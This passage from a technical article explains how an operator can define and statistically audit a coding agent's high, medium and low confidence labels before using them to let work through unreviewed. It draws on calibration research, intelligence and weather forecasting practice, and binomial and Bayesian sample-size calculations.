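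Results differed when Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked the working agent itself how confident it was after every step. They tested ten OpenAI and Anthropic models on 499 software tasks from an easier benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. For four of the ten models, confidence separated successes from failures significantly better after the work than at the first step. Models that reasoned at length before answering did no better than the others.

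In the research tasks, confidence halfway through was almost useless for telling correct answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of at most 0.60. Its mean was 77%. Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing direction. In one set of questions, agents detectably changed approach at least once in 87% of attempts, so an early estimate often described a search the agent later abandoned. Compared with its average over the first 70% of the attempt, final confidence was 15 points higher for correct answers and 6 points lower for wrong ones. In the command-line tasks, where earlier commands alter the files and agents change course less often, the AUROC halfway through was already 0.66 to 0.78.

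A "high" label given at the start of a task can mean something quite different from one given at the end, so an operator needs to know which one the gate uses.

### Correcting the numbers without improving the ranking

Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points in the SWE-bench Pro experiment, but raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per task. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 11 points on successful changes and 12 on failed ones, so it had become more pessimistic about both. Rescaling its original estimates with a simple formula gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01, compared with 0.30 when it looked for bugs first. Claude Opus 4.5 lowered its estimates by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures, which suggests it found some real problems. The result for Gemini was similar, but the difference between successes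 and failures isn't statistically significant for either Claude or Gemini.

Experience of failure had a similar effect in another experiment by Barkan and colleagues. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure, and chose the tasks so that the model could do about half. The models saw the results of the contracts they accepted. All of them remained overconfident, but Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts and began to make a profit. It already had some ability to tell which tasks it could do, and although that ability hadn't improved, it began to use it to decide which contracts to turn down. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and made almost nothing.

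The largest test of recalibration, *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* (Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2025), used 24.8 million code suggestions that developers saw in their editors. It calculated confidence from the probabilities that a small code-completion model assigned to each piece of its own text. It used developers' acceptance of a suggestion as a proxy for the outcome, and they accepted 26% of the suggestions.

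Recalibration cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.301 to 0.092 and the Brier score from 0.300 to 0.195, but predicting the average acceptance rate every time would have scored slightly better, with a Brier score of 0.192. Recalibration couldn't have improved the ranking, because it only rescaled the confidence scores. Adjusting the formula for each developer gave an average improvement of 2% over predicting the average. Confidence was therefore poor at predicting acceptance. It may have predicted correctness better, because developers may reject correct code that isn't what they wanted.

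In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) trained a separate statistical model instead of only rescaling confidence. The model used 48 features of the probabilities the agent's model gave to the text it generated during the whole attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the ECE was 0.656 for the agent's stated confidence and 0.031 for the new model, but the AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644. On easier factual questions, the AUROC rose more, from 0.655 to 0.752, so extra information about how the agent worked can improve ranking. But many commercial models don't give operators access to these probabilities.

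### A score out of 100 is often a coarse label

Keeping a number with each label, as the hurricane forecasters' record suggested, may add less for AI models than it seems to. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had six models answer about 3,100 questions on general knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions, and give a confidence from 0 to 100 for each answer. The models used only 15 to 28 different values, and each model's three most common values accounted for 78 to 92% of its answers.

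Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 68% of its answers a confidence score of 100, and 79% of those were right. GPT-5.2's most common score was 95, which it gave to 42% of its answers, and 85% of those were right. An operator who labeled scores of 90 or more "high" would put most of Gemini's answers in that band. Storing the original score is still useful because it can divide a large band, for instance into answers at 95 and answers at 100.

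When Dai and Wang changed the confidence scale to 0 to 73, GPT-5.2 still chose a multiple of five 77% of the time. On a scale of 60 to 100, the models' ratings clustered near the top and separated right answers from wrong ones less well. On a scale of 3 to 38, one model gave values clearly outside the range 21% of the time.

A 0–20 scale gave the best results for all seven models in that comparison (the original six and one more). Dai and Wang measured how well confidence above a high cut-off separated right answers from wrong ones, with 0 meaning not at all. GPT-5.2 scored 1.92 on the 0–20 scale, 1.84 on 0–100 and 1.68 on 0–5. Part of this difference may come from the cut-off. They set it at 90 or 95% of the scale, so only a 5 counts as high on the 0–5 scale, while several values do on the 0–100 scale.

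*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-32B rated its confidence from 0 to 9, it used only seven values and mostly chose 8 or 9. Yet across four classification tasks, ratings on this scale ranked answers about as well as ratings on a longer one, so the case for any particular scale is weak. These experiments used short questions and numerical scales, so they don't show how well an agent would use the words low, medium and high to rate its work on a long task.

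### Training an agent to predict its own failure

An agent can learn better calibration if its training rewards accurate confidence. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old model, in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. At every step the agent stated the probability $c$ that its attempt would succeed. After the attempt, part of its reward was $1-(c-Y)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true probability of success is $p$, the expected reward is

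$$1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on the stated confidence, so the agent does best by stating the true probability.

Across four versions of this training, the ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Hathidara points out that much of this drop came from learning the base rate. Before training, the agent's mean confidence was 48%, although only 6% of its steps belonged to successful attempts. About 20% of attempts succeeded, but failed attempts contributed far more steps. Training lowered the mean confidence to between 8 and 16%, which doesn't by itself improve ranking.

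Ranking improved somewhat. The AUROC for the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Training that rewarded only the correct answer format made no clear difference. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

The gain came mostly from the agent recognizing hard tasks sooner. When the agent tried the same task several times, training didn't reliably help it tell a successful attempt from a failing one. This ability matters to an operator who runs an agent several times and keeps the result with the highest confidence. In a second game, TextWorld, this ability improved in the first few steps, but the improvement faded over the whole attempt.

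Training also didn't help the agent choose which tasks to attempt. If it had attempted only the half of the ALFWorld tasks it was most confident about early on, it would have succeeded on 36% of them before training and 35 to 36% afterwards. Its overall success rate stayed at about 20%, and it remained overconfident about the steps where its confidence was highest.

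## Fixing what each label claims before counting

An operator who decides what "high" means after seeing the outcomes can make almost any agent look well calibrated. The audit therefore starts with a written definition of each label, completed before anyone sees the outcomes.

Vague wording can also do damage before anyone checks it. When President Kennedy was considering the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%. In writing they told him only that it had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean good odds, according to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* by Friedman, Baker and colleagues. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015) now call for US intelligence analysts to give the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome, partly so that someone can later assess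 the judgment. For an agent's label, that means giving a probability, a deadline and a definition of success.

### Testing order and testing calibration

If the labels have no stated probabilities, an operator can test only whether cases labeled high succeed more often than those labeled medium, and medium more often than low. Calibration measures need a confidence value for every case, as well as a judgment of whether it was correct (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*). The operator is unlikely to find that value in the model developer's documents, since Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports for nine major model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

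In *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026), several models classified 1,097 records of laboratory tests and rated their confidence. Medium-confidence answers disagreed with the reference answers 33% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100% of the time for GPT-OSS 20B, compared with at most 5% for high-confidence answers from either model. The labels are in the right order for both models, but nobody can say whether a 5% error rate is too much for "high" because the paper gave that label no stated meaning.

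Some researchers choose the probability that each label stands for. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) treats low as 30%, medium as 50% and high as 70%. On that scale, the coding agent in the opening example looks underconfident, with a calibration error of 0.034 over its 30 graded changes. If low instead means 40%, medium 70% and high 90%, the error over the same changes is 0.0003.

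Correctly ordered labels aren't enough for a gate. If an agent's tasks labeled high, medium and low succeed 60%, 50% and 40% of the time, the order is right, but a gate that passes the tasks labeled high still lets through four failures in every ten of them.

### A range, a minimum or a single value

If the operator defines "high" as a 90% success rate, the claim is easy to score, but a 97% success rate among items labeled high would count against it, even though the operator would welcome that result.

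Defining a label as a range of probabilities allows some leeway. ODNI's scale for analysts has seven ranges, from 1–5% for "almost no chance" to 95–99% for "almost certain". Neighboring ranges share an endpoint, so an 80% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". An operator should avoid that overlap and specify whether a range applies to every task or to the average across tasks with that label, because the observed frequency tests only the average. Calculating a Brier score also requires turning the range into a single number. *Probabilistic Verification of Storm Prediction Center Convective Outlooks*, by Herman, Nielsen and Schumacher, converts the probability contours on US thunderstorm forecast maps to numbers in two ways, one of which estimates values between the lines.

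The same forecasts also use hatching to mark areas with at least a 10% chance of significant severe weather, such as hail two inches across. Hitchens and Brooks, in *Evaluating the Accuracy and Skill of the SPC's Significant Severe Convective Outlooks*, describe these areas as inherently difficult to evaluate because they lack a well-defined threshold. A 12% chance and a 70% chance both meet the 10% minimum, so the minimum alone can't be used to score calibration.

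A minimum success rate is the best definition of "high" when an operator lets work with that label through unreviewed. The operator mainly needs to know that this work doesn't fail too often, and a claim of "at least 90%" is wrong only if more than 10% of it fails. An agent can meet the minimum by almost never using the label, so the operator should also track how often the agent says "high". Ranges are adequate for "medium" and "low" because people review that work anyway.

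The agent should give a single probability along with the label. If it gives a range, the operator can ask for one number. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that analysts can always condense a range of probabilities into a clearer single value. Friedman, Baker and their colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts of world events to match the categories analysts use, and the forecasts consistently became less accurate. People made those forecasts, and AI models use fewer distinct numbers, so agents may lose less accuracy from rounding.

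### Probability and the grounds for it

"High confidence" can also mean that an estimate has good grounds, whatever the estimate is. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018) gives the example of a shuffled deck. The chance that a card is black is one in two and the chance that it is an ace is one in thirteen, but the grounds for both estimates are equally good. Conversely, an analyst might give a candidate a 50% chance of winning after a rigorous study, or because she knows nothing about the race.

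A judgment can seem very likely and still get a low confidence label because the evidence for it is incomplete. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told President Bush that a suspected reactor in Syria was of course part of a weapons program. But Hayden couldn't find the rest of the program, so he gave the judgment with low confidence, and Bush decided not to strike.

ODNI forbids analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, but confusion between the two has persisted. The US National Intelligence University (NIU, 2024) reports that most agencies agreed on the labels low, moderate and high but disagreed about the criteria for them. NIU calls an "almost certainly" judgment made with low confidence nonsensical. Hayden gave Bush roughly that kind of judgment, and his position seems coherent because he had strong reasons to infer a weapons program but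 little direct evidence of one.

Readers often have to treat confidence as probability. A 2017 US assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election judged that President Putin wanted to help Donald Trump win. The CIA and FBI had high confidence in this and the National Security Agency moderate confidence, but the key judgments used none of the report's own terms for likelihood. Friedman and colleagues conclude that confidence levels in effect sort judgments into three bands of probability.

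An agent could confuse the strength of its evidence with the probability that its work will succeed. Suppose it studies a fault thoroughly and finds that its repair will work only if another company's server responds in a certain way, which has a 50% chance of happening. The agent has excellent grounds for that estimate. If it labels the change high confidence for that reason, a gate that accepts high-confidence changes will pass work that fails half the time. The operator should therefore define the label as the probability of success and have the agent record its grounds separately, such as which tests it ran. The agent could also record how much further checking might change its estimate, which would help a reviewer decide whether to run another test.

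### Defining success

Passing automated tests is a convenient but weak criterion. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had four open-source maintainers review 296 changes written by agents (*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026). The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions.

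The maintainers also judged human changes that the projects had already merged, without knowing who had written what, and accepted only 68% of them. If success means one maintainer's approval, an agent whose work is as good as those changes would miss a 90% target because maintainers reject some good work. The 68% may not be typical, since the maintainers worked without some of their usual automated checks. An operator can measure how often a judge rejects good work by mixing in some changes already known to be good.

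Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, some because the tests reject working code and others because they pass incomplete code. Kaddour and colleagues used this benchmark to measure overconfidence, so the success rates they reported may be too low. But even if 30 of their 100 tasks were broken and each had a success wrongly marked as a failure, the three models' success rates would be at most 65%, 52% and 57%, still below each model's mean confidence.

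A confidence label covers harm and permission only if the definition of success accounts for them. A change can pass its tests and stay in place for a month while exposing customer data, or do its job by altering files the agent had no permission to touch. The operator can count such changes as failures but should also log the type of failure, or a data leak and a misaligned button will look the same in the results.

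### Deadlines, retries and new versions

A deadline needs a defined starting point. Until 1967, the National Hurricane Center counted a 24-hour forecast from its release, and since then it has counted from the start of the forecast cycle, which could be four hours earlier. The choice of starting point can bias a comparison of labels, so the count should start when the change goes live. If a 30-day deadline instead runs from when the agent finishes, a change labeled medium that waits a week for review has only 23 days in use in which to fail, while a change labeled high that goes live immediately has all 30.

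The label to audit is the one the gate acts on, and small differences in timing can matter. In *DualStake*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked small research agents for their confidence after the last search and again after they wrote the answer. The agents had the same evidence both times, but the earlier figure was better calibrated in all four versions tested. Lin and colleagues warn that when labels from different stages are pooled, overconfidence at one stage can cancel out underconfidence at another. Later labels shouldn't replace earlier ones in the log. In 2005, the Hurricane Center stopped overwriting its original forecasts with special updates, and when both exist for the same time, it checks the original.

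Retries can make it unclear what counts as one case. Suppose an agent marks three attempts at a task high, and only the third works. That is one success in three attempts, or one in one task. For a gate, each change that reaches it should count as one case. If the first two attempts never left the agent's test environment, only the third counts, but if they went live, they count as two failures. Several labels from one attempt don't add cases, because the attempt has only one outcome. Lin and colleagues collected 954 confidence estimates from 300 attempts but had only 300 outcomes.

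Changing an agent's tools can change what its labels mean. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, looked at questions that a small model got wrong both with and without tools. Web search raised its mean confidence in those wrong answers from 86% to 91% on one set of questions, while a code interpreter lowered it from 97% to 91% on a set of math problems. So an operator should start a new record when the agent gets a new tool, a new model or new instructions for using the labels. Restarting after every small prompt edit would leave hardly any outcomes to count, so minor edits can go in a dated log instead.

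### A specimen statement

For the coding agent in the opening example, the statement might read as follows.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| High | At least 90% of these changes succeed. |
| Medium | At least 60% but less than 90% succeed. |
| Low | Less than 60% succeed. |
| Order | High changes succeed more often than medium ones, and medium more often than low. |
| Success | The change passes its tests and alters only permitted files. For 30 days after it goes live, nobody has to revert or repair it, and nobody traces a security breach or data loss to it. |
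| Reviewed changes | If a reviewer has to correct a fault before the change goes live, it fails. If a reviewer rejects the change, it has no graded outcome unless the judge tests it separately. |
| Judge | An engineer who did not review the change and cannot see its label. |
| Label | The last one the agent gives before the gate acts. The agent gives it after finishing the work, and its instructions include the definitions above. |
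| Case | One change that reaches the gate. A new attempt after a failure is a new case, linked to the same task. |
| Exclusions | Only tasks that the requester cancels before the agent gives a label. |
| New record | A new model version, different tools, new instructions for the labels or a new definition of success. |

The team should base the 90% on how many failures the company can tolerate in unreviewed work, not on the 92% already observed. If the team writes the statement only now, it can use its 30 known outcomes to check whether the claims are plausible, but changes graded afterward are a fairer test.

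The team should log every change, including those nobody grades, with these fields:

- the task, the type of work and the attempt number
- the label, the agent's probability and the time it gave them
- the agent's grounds, including the tests it ran
- the versions of the model and the instructions, and the tools available
- whether the gate passed or held the change, and what any reviewer did to it
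- the date the change went live
- the outcome, who judged it, when and on what evidence
- the type of failure and any harm, or the reason nobody has graded the change

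## How many outcomes each label needs

The coding agent in the opening example succeeded in 11 of the 12 graded changes it had labeled high, or 92%, just above the 90% minimum in the specimen statement. But an agent that succeeds only 75% of the time would do at least as well in about one of every six batches of 12. The number of outcomes needed to rule out such an agent depends mostly on how high the claimed rate is and how independent the outcomes are.

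### An interval for one band

Suppose the team grades a random sample of $n$ changes from a band whose overall success rate is $p$, and the outcomes are independent. The number of successes $X$ then follows a binomial distribution:

$$P(X = x) = \binom{n}{x}\, p^x (1-p)^{n-x}$$

The changes can differ in difficulty, because a change drawn at random from the band still succeeds with probability $p$. The model does not hold if the sample is unrepresentative, and none of the intervals below corrects for that.

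The Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, contains every success rate that the counts don't rule out. Take 27 successes in 30. The lower limit $L$ is the rate at which 27 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit $U$ is the rate at which 27 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time:

$$\sum_{j=27}^{30} \binom{30}{j} L^j (1-L)^{30-j} = 0.025 \qquad \sum_{j=0}^{27} \binom{30}{j} U^j (1-U)^{30-j} = 0.025$$

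Solving these gives 73% and 98%. Statisticians call the interval exact because it uses the binomial distribution rather than an approximation. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) points out that the name is slightly misleading, because the interval contains the true rate in at least 95% of samples, and usually in more.

A Bayesian calculation gives the probability that the true rate is at least 90%, which is closer to what an operator wants to know. It needs a prior, a distribution that describes what the operator believed about the rate before seeing any outcomes. A beta prior makes the arithmetic easy. If the prior is Beta($a$, $b$), then after $s$ successes and $f$ failures the posterior, which describes the operator's updated belief, is Beta($a+s$, $b+f$), so $a$ and $b$ act like successes and failures counted in advance.

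A Beta(1, 1) prior treats all success rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After 27 successes in 30, it becomes Beta(28, 4), which has a mean of 87.5% and puts 95% of its probability between 74% and 96%. The probability that the true rate is at least 90% is only 38%, even though the observed rate is 90%, partly because the prior put nine tenths of its weight below 90%.

The textbook interval, the observed frequency plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable when few outcomes are known. For 27 in 30 it runs from 79% to 101%, and for 30 in 30 it shrinks to a single point at 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests of language models and found that these nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance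 with Applications to Large Language Models*, found that with high success rates and fewer than 50 cases, they often contained the true rate less than 90% of the time, and sometimes 60% or less.

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Bayesian interval or an approximation called the Wilson interval, because they consider Clopper-Pearson too wide. For 27 in 30, the Wilson interval runs from 74% to 97%, and each limit is within a point or two of the Clopper-Pearson limit. Anglin considers both Wilson and Clopper-Pearson reasonable. Clopper-Pearson seems the better default for a label that lets work through unreviewed, because its wider interval comes with a firmer guarantee.

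Narrower margins require many more outcomes. Using a different interval close to Wilson's, Anglin calculates that a band with a true rate of 90% needs 40 outcomes for a margin of 10 points either way, 145 for a margin of 5 and 562 for a margin of 2.5.

The team in the opening example has far fewer:

| Label | Succeeded | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High | 11 of 12 | 62% to 99.8% |
| Medium | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |
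| Low | 3 of 8 | 9% to 76% |

The labels may still carry information even though all three intervals overlap. If the high and low labels were unrelated to success, the 14 successes among the 20 changes with those labels would fall at random, and the high band would get 11 or more of them only 1.8% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The same test gives 23% for high against medium and 18% for medium against low. So the team has fair evidence that changes labelled high succeed more often than those labelled low, but little evidence for the differences between high and medium or between medium and low, which the specimen statement also claims.

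### Runs of successes

An operator who wants to show that a band succeeds at least 90% of the time has to rule out every lower rate. If the true rate is $p_0$ or less, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is at most $p_0^n$. Requiring this to be no more than 5% gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln p_0}$$

For $p_0 = 0.9$ the right-hand side is 28.4, so the operator needs 29 successes in a row. If one outcome is a failure, the condition must also include the chance of exactly one failure. It becomes $p_0^n + n\,p_0^{n-1}(1-p_0) \le 0.05$, and the operator needs 46 outcomes in total.

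| Rate to support | Outcomes needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

If none of the outcomes are failures, the number needed is about 3 divided by the failure rate the operator will tolerate. Supporting a claim of 99% success therefore takes about 300 outcomes without a failure, or two and a half years of results for a team that grades ten changes a month.

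These figures put the whole 5% risk of error on one side because the operator is testing only a minimum, whereas the exact interval above splits the risk between its two ends. After $n$ successes and no failures, the interval's lower limit is $0.025^{1/n}$, the mirror image of the formula that *Scoring What Matters* (2026) gives for an event that never happens in $n$ draws. That limit is 88% after 29 successes and reaches 90% after 36. A report should state which convention it uses.

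The operator has to choose beforehand where the run starts. An agent that succeeds 85% of the time has less than a 1% chance of getting its next 29 changes right, but an operator who keeps watching for 29 correct changes in a row anywhere in its history will eventually find them.

Relying on a short run with no failures is also a poor way to test a good agent. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time, well above the 90% minimum, has only a 23% chance of 29 successes in a row. A test with an 80% chance of showing that such an agent exceeds 90% needs about 180 outcomes and has to allow for some failures.

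Outcomes can fail to support a claim without refuting it. With 30 outcomes and a 5% risk of error in each direction, a perfect record supports "at least 90%" and seven or more failures refute it. Anything from one to six failures does neither, and that includes 27 successes in 30.

### When a band has five outcomes

An agent that rarely uses a label may have only five graded outcomes for it. For five successes out of five, *Confidence Interval of Probability Estimator of Laplace Smoothing* (2017) puts the 99% limits on the success rate at 35% and 100% by the Clopper-Pearson method, and at 41% and 99.9% with a uniform prior. With 1,000 outcomes, the two methods give almost the same limits.

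A uniform prior is one possible choice, and with five outcomes the choice of prior matters more than the data. The next table shows the probability that the true rate is at least 90% under three priors. The trusting prior, Beta(9, 1), is equivalent to nine earlier successes and one failure, and the skeptical prior, Beta(6, 4), is equivalent to six successes and four failures.

| Prior | Before any outcomes | After 5 successes in 5 | After 95 successes in 100 |
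|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10% | 47% | 95% |
| Trusting | 61% | 77% | 97% |
| Skeptical | 1% | 4% | 77% |

After five outcomes, all successful, two reasonable people with different priors could put the probability at 77% and 4%. After 100 outcomes, they would mostly agree. An operator with only five outcomes should therefore publish the result under more than one prior, or report that the band has too few outcomes. If the operator must use a single prior, the overconfidence researchers have measured in agents is a reason to choose a skeptical one.

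The operator can also use related outcomes, which statisticians call borrowing strength. Suppose the previous version of the agent succeeded in 45 of 50 changes marked high, and the team thinks the new version is similar but not identical. The team might count each old outcome as a fifth of a new one, which adds nine successes and one failure to the uniform prior. If the new version then succeeds in five of five changes marked high, including the old outcomes narrows the 95% interval for its success rate from 54–99.6% to 70–98%. The discount is a judgment, so the team should choose it before grading any of the new version's changes.

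Using one label's outcomes to help estimate another's success rate is riskier than borrowing outcomes within a label, between similar repositories or versions. A standard model that assumes the three labels have similar success rates pulls each estimate toward the average, most strongly where outcomes are few. This assumes part of the answer, because the audit is meant to find out whether the rates differ. Assuming that high-confidence work succeeds at least as often as medium-confidence work has the same drawback, since the order of the labels is one of the claims being checked. Even within a label, borrowing makes sense only if the operator would use the same evidence if it were unfavorable.

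### Outcomes that come in groups

Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, show chance variation on a reliability diagram by adding consistency bars. These mark the range where an observed frequency would probably fall if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. Bröcker and Smith find the range by resampling, repeatedly simulating outcomes under that assumption. With three labels, the binomial distribution gives the range directly. If high means 90%, the 95% bar runs from 67% to 100% with 12 outcomes and from 77% to 100% with 30.

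In 2007 the National Hurricane Center's 263 medium forecasts for the Atlantic gave storms an average probability of 28%, and storms followed 18% of the forecasts. These outcomes weren't independent. The Center issues forecasts every six hours, so a disturbance that lasts two days gets eight of them, and a single storm can make several come true. The gap is therefore weaker evidence of miscalibration than it would be with 263 independent outcomes, for which the consistency bar runs from about 23% to 33%.

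Pinson, McSharry and Madsen (2010), in *Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables*, criticized Bröcker and Smith's bars for assuming that outcomes are independent. They showed that correlation between successive outcomes also moves reliable forecasts off the diagonal, and they built wider bars to allow for it. They accept that independence may be a fair assumption for yes-or-no events when the forecasts at one probability are scattered across the season. Forecasts of the same disturbance six hours apart don't meet that condition.

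The usual correction is the design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced for surveys that interview several people in each neighborhood. If outcomes come in groups of $m$, and $r$ is the share of their total variance that lies between groups, the variance of the observed frequency grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\,r$$

When $r$ is 0, the outcomes in a group are no more alike than any others, and when $r$ is 1 they are all the same. Dividing the number of outcomes by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent outcomes that would be equally informative.

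Suppose the coding agent's 60 graded outcomes come from ten code bases, six from each, and $r$ is 0.2. The design effect is $1 + 5 \times 0.2 = 2$, so the 60 outcomes give only as much information as 30 independent ones. If 54 of the 60 are successes, treating them as independent gives an exact interval of 79% to 96%. Correcting for the design effect gives the interval for 27 successes in 30, which is 73% to 98%.

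With few groups, even this is too optimistic, because the variation between groups is hard to estimate. Anglin tested a further correction based on the number of groups. In simulations with 20 groups of about 30 outcomes, it raised coverage from 93.0% to 94.7%. For ten groups, the correction multiplies the effective sample size by about 0.75, which gives the 60 outcomes an effective sample size of 23.

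Grading more changes from the same code bases soon stops helping. With $k$ groups, the effective sample size can't exceed $k/r$, however many outcomes each group supplies. Ten code bases with $r = 0.2$ are worth at most 50 independent outcomes, which is too few to support a claim of 99%, since that needs 299. A team that can grade 60 changes will learn more from one change in each of 60 code bases than from six in each of ten.

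This reasoning assumes that the operator wants to know how the agent will do in other code bases. If the operator has only ten code bases and will never use the agent elsewhere, the differences between them are part of what the operator is measuring, not a source of sampling error. A random sample of changes from all ten then needs no correction for grouping by code base. Other groupings can still matter, such as a week when a faulty test server made many changes fail together.

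Nobody knows $r$ in advance, and a few groups give only a rough estimate of it, so it is sensible to repeat the calculation with several values. For ten groups of six, the 60 outcomes are equivalent to 48 independent ones if $r = 0.05$, but only 17 if $r = 0.5$. If the conclusion changes within that range, the audit needs more groups.

The same calculation changes the conclusion about the Atlantic forecasts. If the medium forecasts came in groups of eight with $r = 0.5$, which is a guess, the 263 forecasts held about as much information as 58 independent ones. The consistency bar would then run from about 16% to 40%, so the observed 18% would be unsurprising. In the next two seasons, storms followed 31% of the medium forecasts, which also suggests that the low figure for 2007 was partly chance.

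### Why a finely graded score is harder to check

If an agent gives a score from 0 to 100 instead of one of three labels, the score is calibrated only if it matches the success rate at every value the agent can give. Calibration is then a claim about a whole curve, as Bröcker (2020) explains in *Uniform reliability tests for forecasting systems with small lead time*. Few outcomes share exactly the same score, so researchers usually rely on a binned estimate such as the ECE.

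That estimate is biased upward when the scores are well calibrated. Suppose every outcome in bin $k$ succeeds with exactly the stated probability $p_k$. The observed frequency from $n_k$ outcomes will still miss $p_k$ by chance, and the average squared miss is $p_k(1-p_k)/n_k$. Weighting each bin by its share of the $N$ outcomes and adding up gives the squared calibration error that a perfect forecaster should expect to be charged with:

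$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$$

Chance misses in opposite directions don't cancel, because squaring makes them all positive. Each extra bin adds a term to the sum, so the bias grows. With 200 outcomes and 15 evenly spaced bins, a perfectly calibrated score would typically appear off by about 11 percentage points. With the same number of outcomes, three perfectly calibrated labels that stand for 90%, 70% and 40% would appear off by about 5 points.

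Reading the coding agent's labels as 90%, 70% and 40% gave a squared calibration error of 0.0003 over the 30 changes. By the formula, a perfectly calibrated agent would average 0.018 over the same changes, so the close match is mostly luck. Reading the labels as 70%, 50% and 30% gave an error of 0.034, and a perfectly calibrated agent would average 0.022, so the 30 outcomes are only weak evidence against that reading.

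Resolution is also biased upward. Three labels unrelated to the outcomes would still have a resolution of about 0.014 in 30 changes with a base rate of 70%. The example's resolution is 0.047, which is consistent with the earlier finding that high and low probably differ.

*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2022) measured the bias using simulated scores with the same statistics as those of real image classifiers. The usual estimate, with 15 bins of equal width, was most biased when the simulated classifier was perfectly calibrated. Choosing a recalibration method by this estimate gave the best choice for three of ten real models, compared with seven for a less biased estimate.

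Roelofs and colleagues also simulated how often a test would catch a miscalibrated score, with the false alarm rate set at 5%. Detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 outcomes. With fewer than 500 outcomes, the test reliably detected only errors above 10%. Those figures include the better of their estimates, which assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. That assumption is reasonable for the classifiers they studied, but it may not hold for an agent's labels.

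Subtracting the expected bias helps, but the corrected estimates vary more from sample to sample, as Siegert (2013) observed in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*. The bootstrap, which resamples the data to produce error bars, is not a safe way to show that variation. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, found that bootstrap intervals contain the true calibration error too rarely, especially when that error is small.

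No amount of data is enough unless the auditor assumes something about the curve. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2023) proves that if the true success rate can be any continuous function of the score, any test with a 5% false alarm rate will miss some badly miscalibrated scores at least 95% of the time, whatever the sample size. On those scores, the test does no better than raising an alarm at random. The difficult cases are curves that swing between overconfidence and underconfidence many times over a tiny range of scores, because for any number of outcomes, a curve can swing too rapidly for the auditor to detect.

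Real scores probably don't behave so wildly, and the test that Lee and colleagues propose works when the curve is smooth enough. But the outcomes can't confirm that it is. In *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025) describe the dilemma this creates for binning. If the bins are used only to estimate the error of the underlying score, the estimate depends on where the bin edges fall. If the bins are part of the classifier's output, simple methods are enough, but the classifier may lose accuracy.

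For an agent that gives three labels, calibration comes down to three success rates. For forecasts with a limited set of values, Lee and colleagues run an exact binomial test on each value and divide the permitted false alarm rate among the tests. With three labels, an overall rate of 5% allows 1.67% for each test. At this stricter threshold, refuting a claim of "at least 90%" with 30 outcomes takes eight failures instead of seven.

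This test needs far fewer outcomes than the 10,000 above. If a label claims at least 90% and the true rate is 80%, about 70 outcomes give an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall. If the true rate is 88%, it takes about 1,500 for the same chance. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the earlier test looks for many kinds of error and this one looks only for a shortfall in a single band, which is what the operator of a gate needs to detect.

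### The cost of checking every day

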